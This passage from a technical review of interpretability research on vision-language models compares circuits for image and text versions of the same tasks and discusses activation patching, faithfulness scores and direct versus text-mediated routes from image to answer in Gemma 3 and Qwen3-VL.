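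The distances could also be shorter because hallucinated answers have fewer paths that start in the image. Those paths tend to be long, since the image takes up 256 positions. The researchers could check this by comparing how much of the influence on each answer comes from image positions and how much from text.

### The same task in pictures and in words

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison, using a method that works with the model's own components. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, they gave three models the same five tasks in pictures and in text. The tasks were counting objects, arithmetic, naming the colour of an object at a given place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. One of the models was Gemma 3 12B, a larger model from the same family as the one traced.

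A circuit here is a set of attention heads and MLP neurons at particular positions. To find it, Nikankin and colleagues paired each prompt with one that had a different answer. They estimated how much replacing each component's activation with its value from the other prompt would change the output, and kept the components with the largest effects. They then tested the circuit by replacing everything outside it. The measure was faithfulness, which compares how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the other one:

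$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{D_{\text{circuit}} - D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $D$ is the difference between the two answers' output scores, measured with only the circuit intact, with no component intact and with the full model. If these values are 3.2, −1 and 4, the faithfulness is (3.2 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.84. For every task, they used the smallest circuit that scored above 0.8. Yang and colleagues report no comparable score for their circuits, so it isn't clear how much of the model's behaviour they explain.

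On average, the circuits contained 7 percent of the components for text and 15 percent for pictures, partly because a picture has more positions. Nikankin and colleagues divided them into three parts and measured how much the two versions overlapped, on a scale where 0 is the overlap of random circuits and 100 percent means identical ones. They also swapped each part between the text and picture circuits:

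| Part of the circuit | Average overlap | After swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the picture or the text describing it | Almost 0 | Faithfulness fell to the level of random components |
| Positions of the question | 12% | Little change |
| Last position, where the model answers | 38% | Little change |

The models thus seem to process the content of pictures and text differently, then use largely interchangeable components to answer. This fits Yang and colleagues' description of separate visual and semantic streams that join later. It also somewhat supports their view, given in the appendix, that the model adds numbers in semantic space, since arithmetic was one of the tasks. But the whole arithmetic problem was visible in the picture, so the model could have done part of the calculation at the image positions before it reached the question.

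The methods give less consistent results on how deep in the model image representations become similar to text. Nikankin and colleagues compared the activations of image tokens with those of the corresponding text. The similarity generally increased with depth, but in Gemma 3 12B it was already high through most of the model. That is hard to reconcile with image and text representations converging late, around layer 20, in the 4B model. The difference in model size may matter. The measurements also aren't equivalent, because two activations can point in similar directions overall even if few individual features respond to both pictures and words.

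To test whether the similarity matters, Nikankin and colleagues copied the image tokens' activations from a later layer back into an earlier one. This raised accuracy on pictures by an average of 4.6 points and closed about a third of the gap to text. For counting in Gemma 3 12B, the best result was a gain of 2.9 points, from moving activations from around layer 36 to around layer 5. They searched for the best layers for each task, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. The same procedure usually helped less with text, which suggests that the extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

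These circuits have an advantage over transcoder graphs because they include attention heads and the researchers tested them in the original model. But listing heads and neurons doesn't explain what they represent, so it can't reveal details such as a sea lion feature in the trace of an otter or a hand that activates the number five. The two methods would complement each other if someone applied both to the same model and prompts.

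### Two routes from the picture to the answer

Swapping whole activations between runs also helps to interpret the traces. Salazar and colleagues found that when Qwen3-VL-4B names an object, the last position takes the information directly from the image tokens, but when it describes how two objects are arranged, the information first passes to the words of the question. They tested this by replacing the activations at the text positions with those from a run on a different picture. On photographs, the answer followed the replaced activations in only 3.3 percent of cases for naming objects, compared with 91.4 percent for describing arrangements.

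More of the information about the object also passed through the text when the prompt listed the possible answers. The prompts for Mars and the sea otter had no such list, so their graphs should show a mostly direct route. The direct path from the hand to the answer 5 fits this pattern, although Salazar and colleagues didn't test counting.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a similar result for pictures of familiar objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. In nine models, swapping activations at the text positions changed at most 2 percent of the answers, while swapping those at the image positions accounted for most of the effect.

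These findings change how to interpret the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who blocked attention in LLaVA models and concluded that visual information mostly reaches the answer through the question. When Salazar and colleagues also blocked the direct route, Qwen3-VL-4B could still name the objects because it switched to the route through the text. Blocking a connection can therefore show what a model can do without it, but not whether the model normally uses it.

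Removing features or patches can have the same problem. If suppressing the sea lion feature left "otter" unchanged, the feature might still have contributed to the original answer, with other features compensating for its removal. Exchanging activations between two pictures is a better test here because it leaves both routes open. Applied to Gemma 3 4B, it would also show whether the graphs correctly weight the direct edges from the image to the last position.
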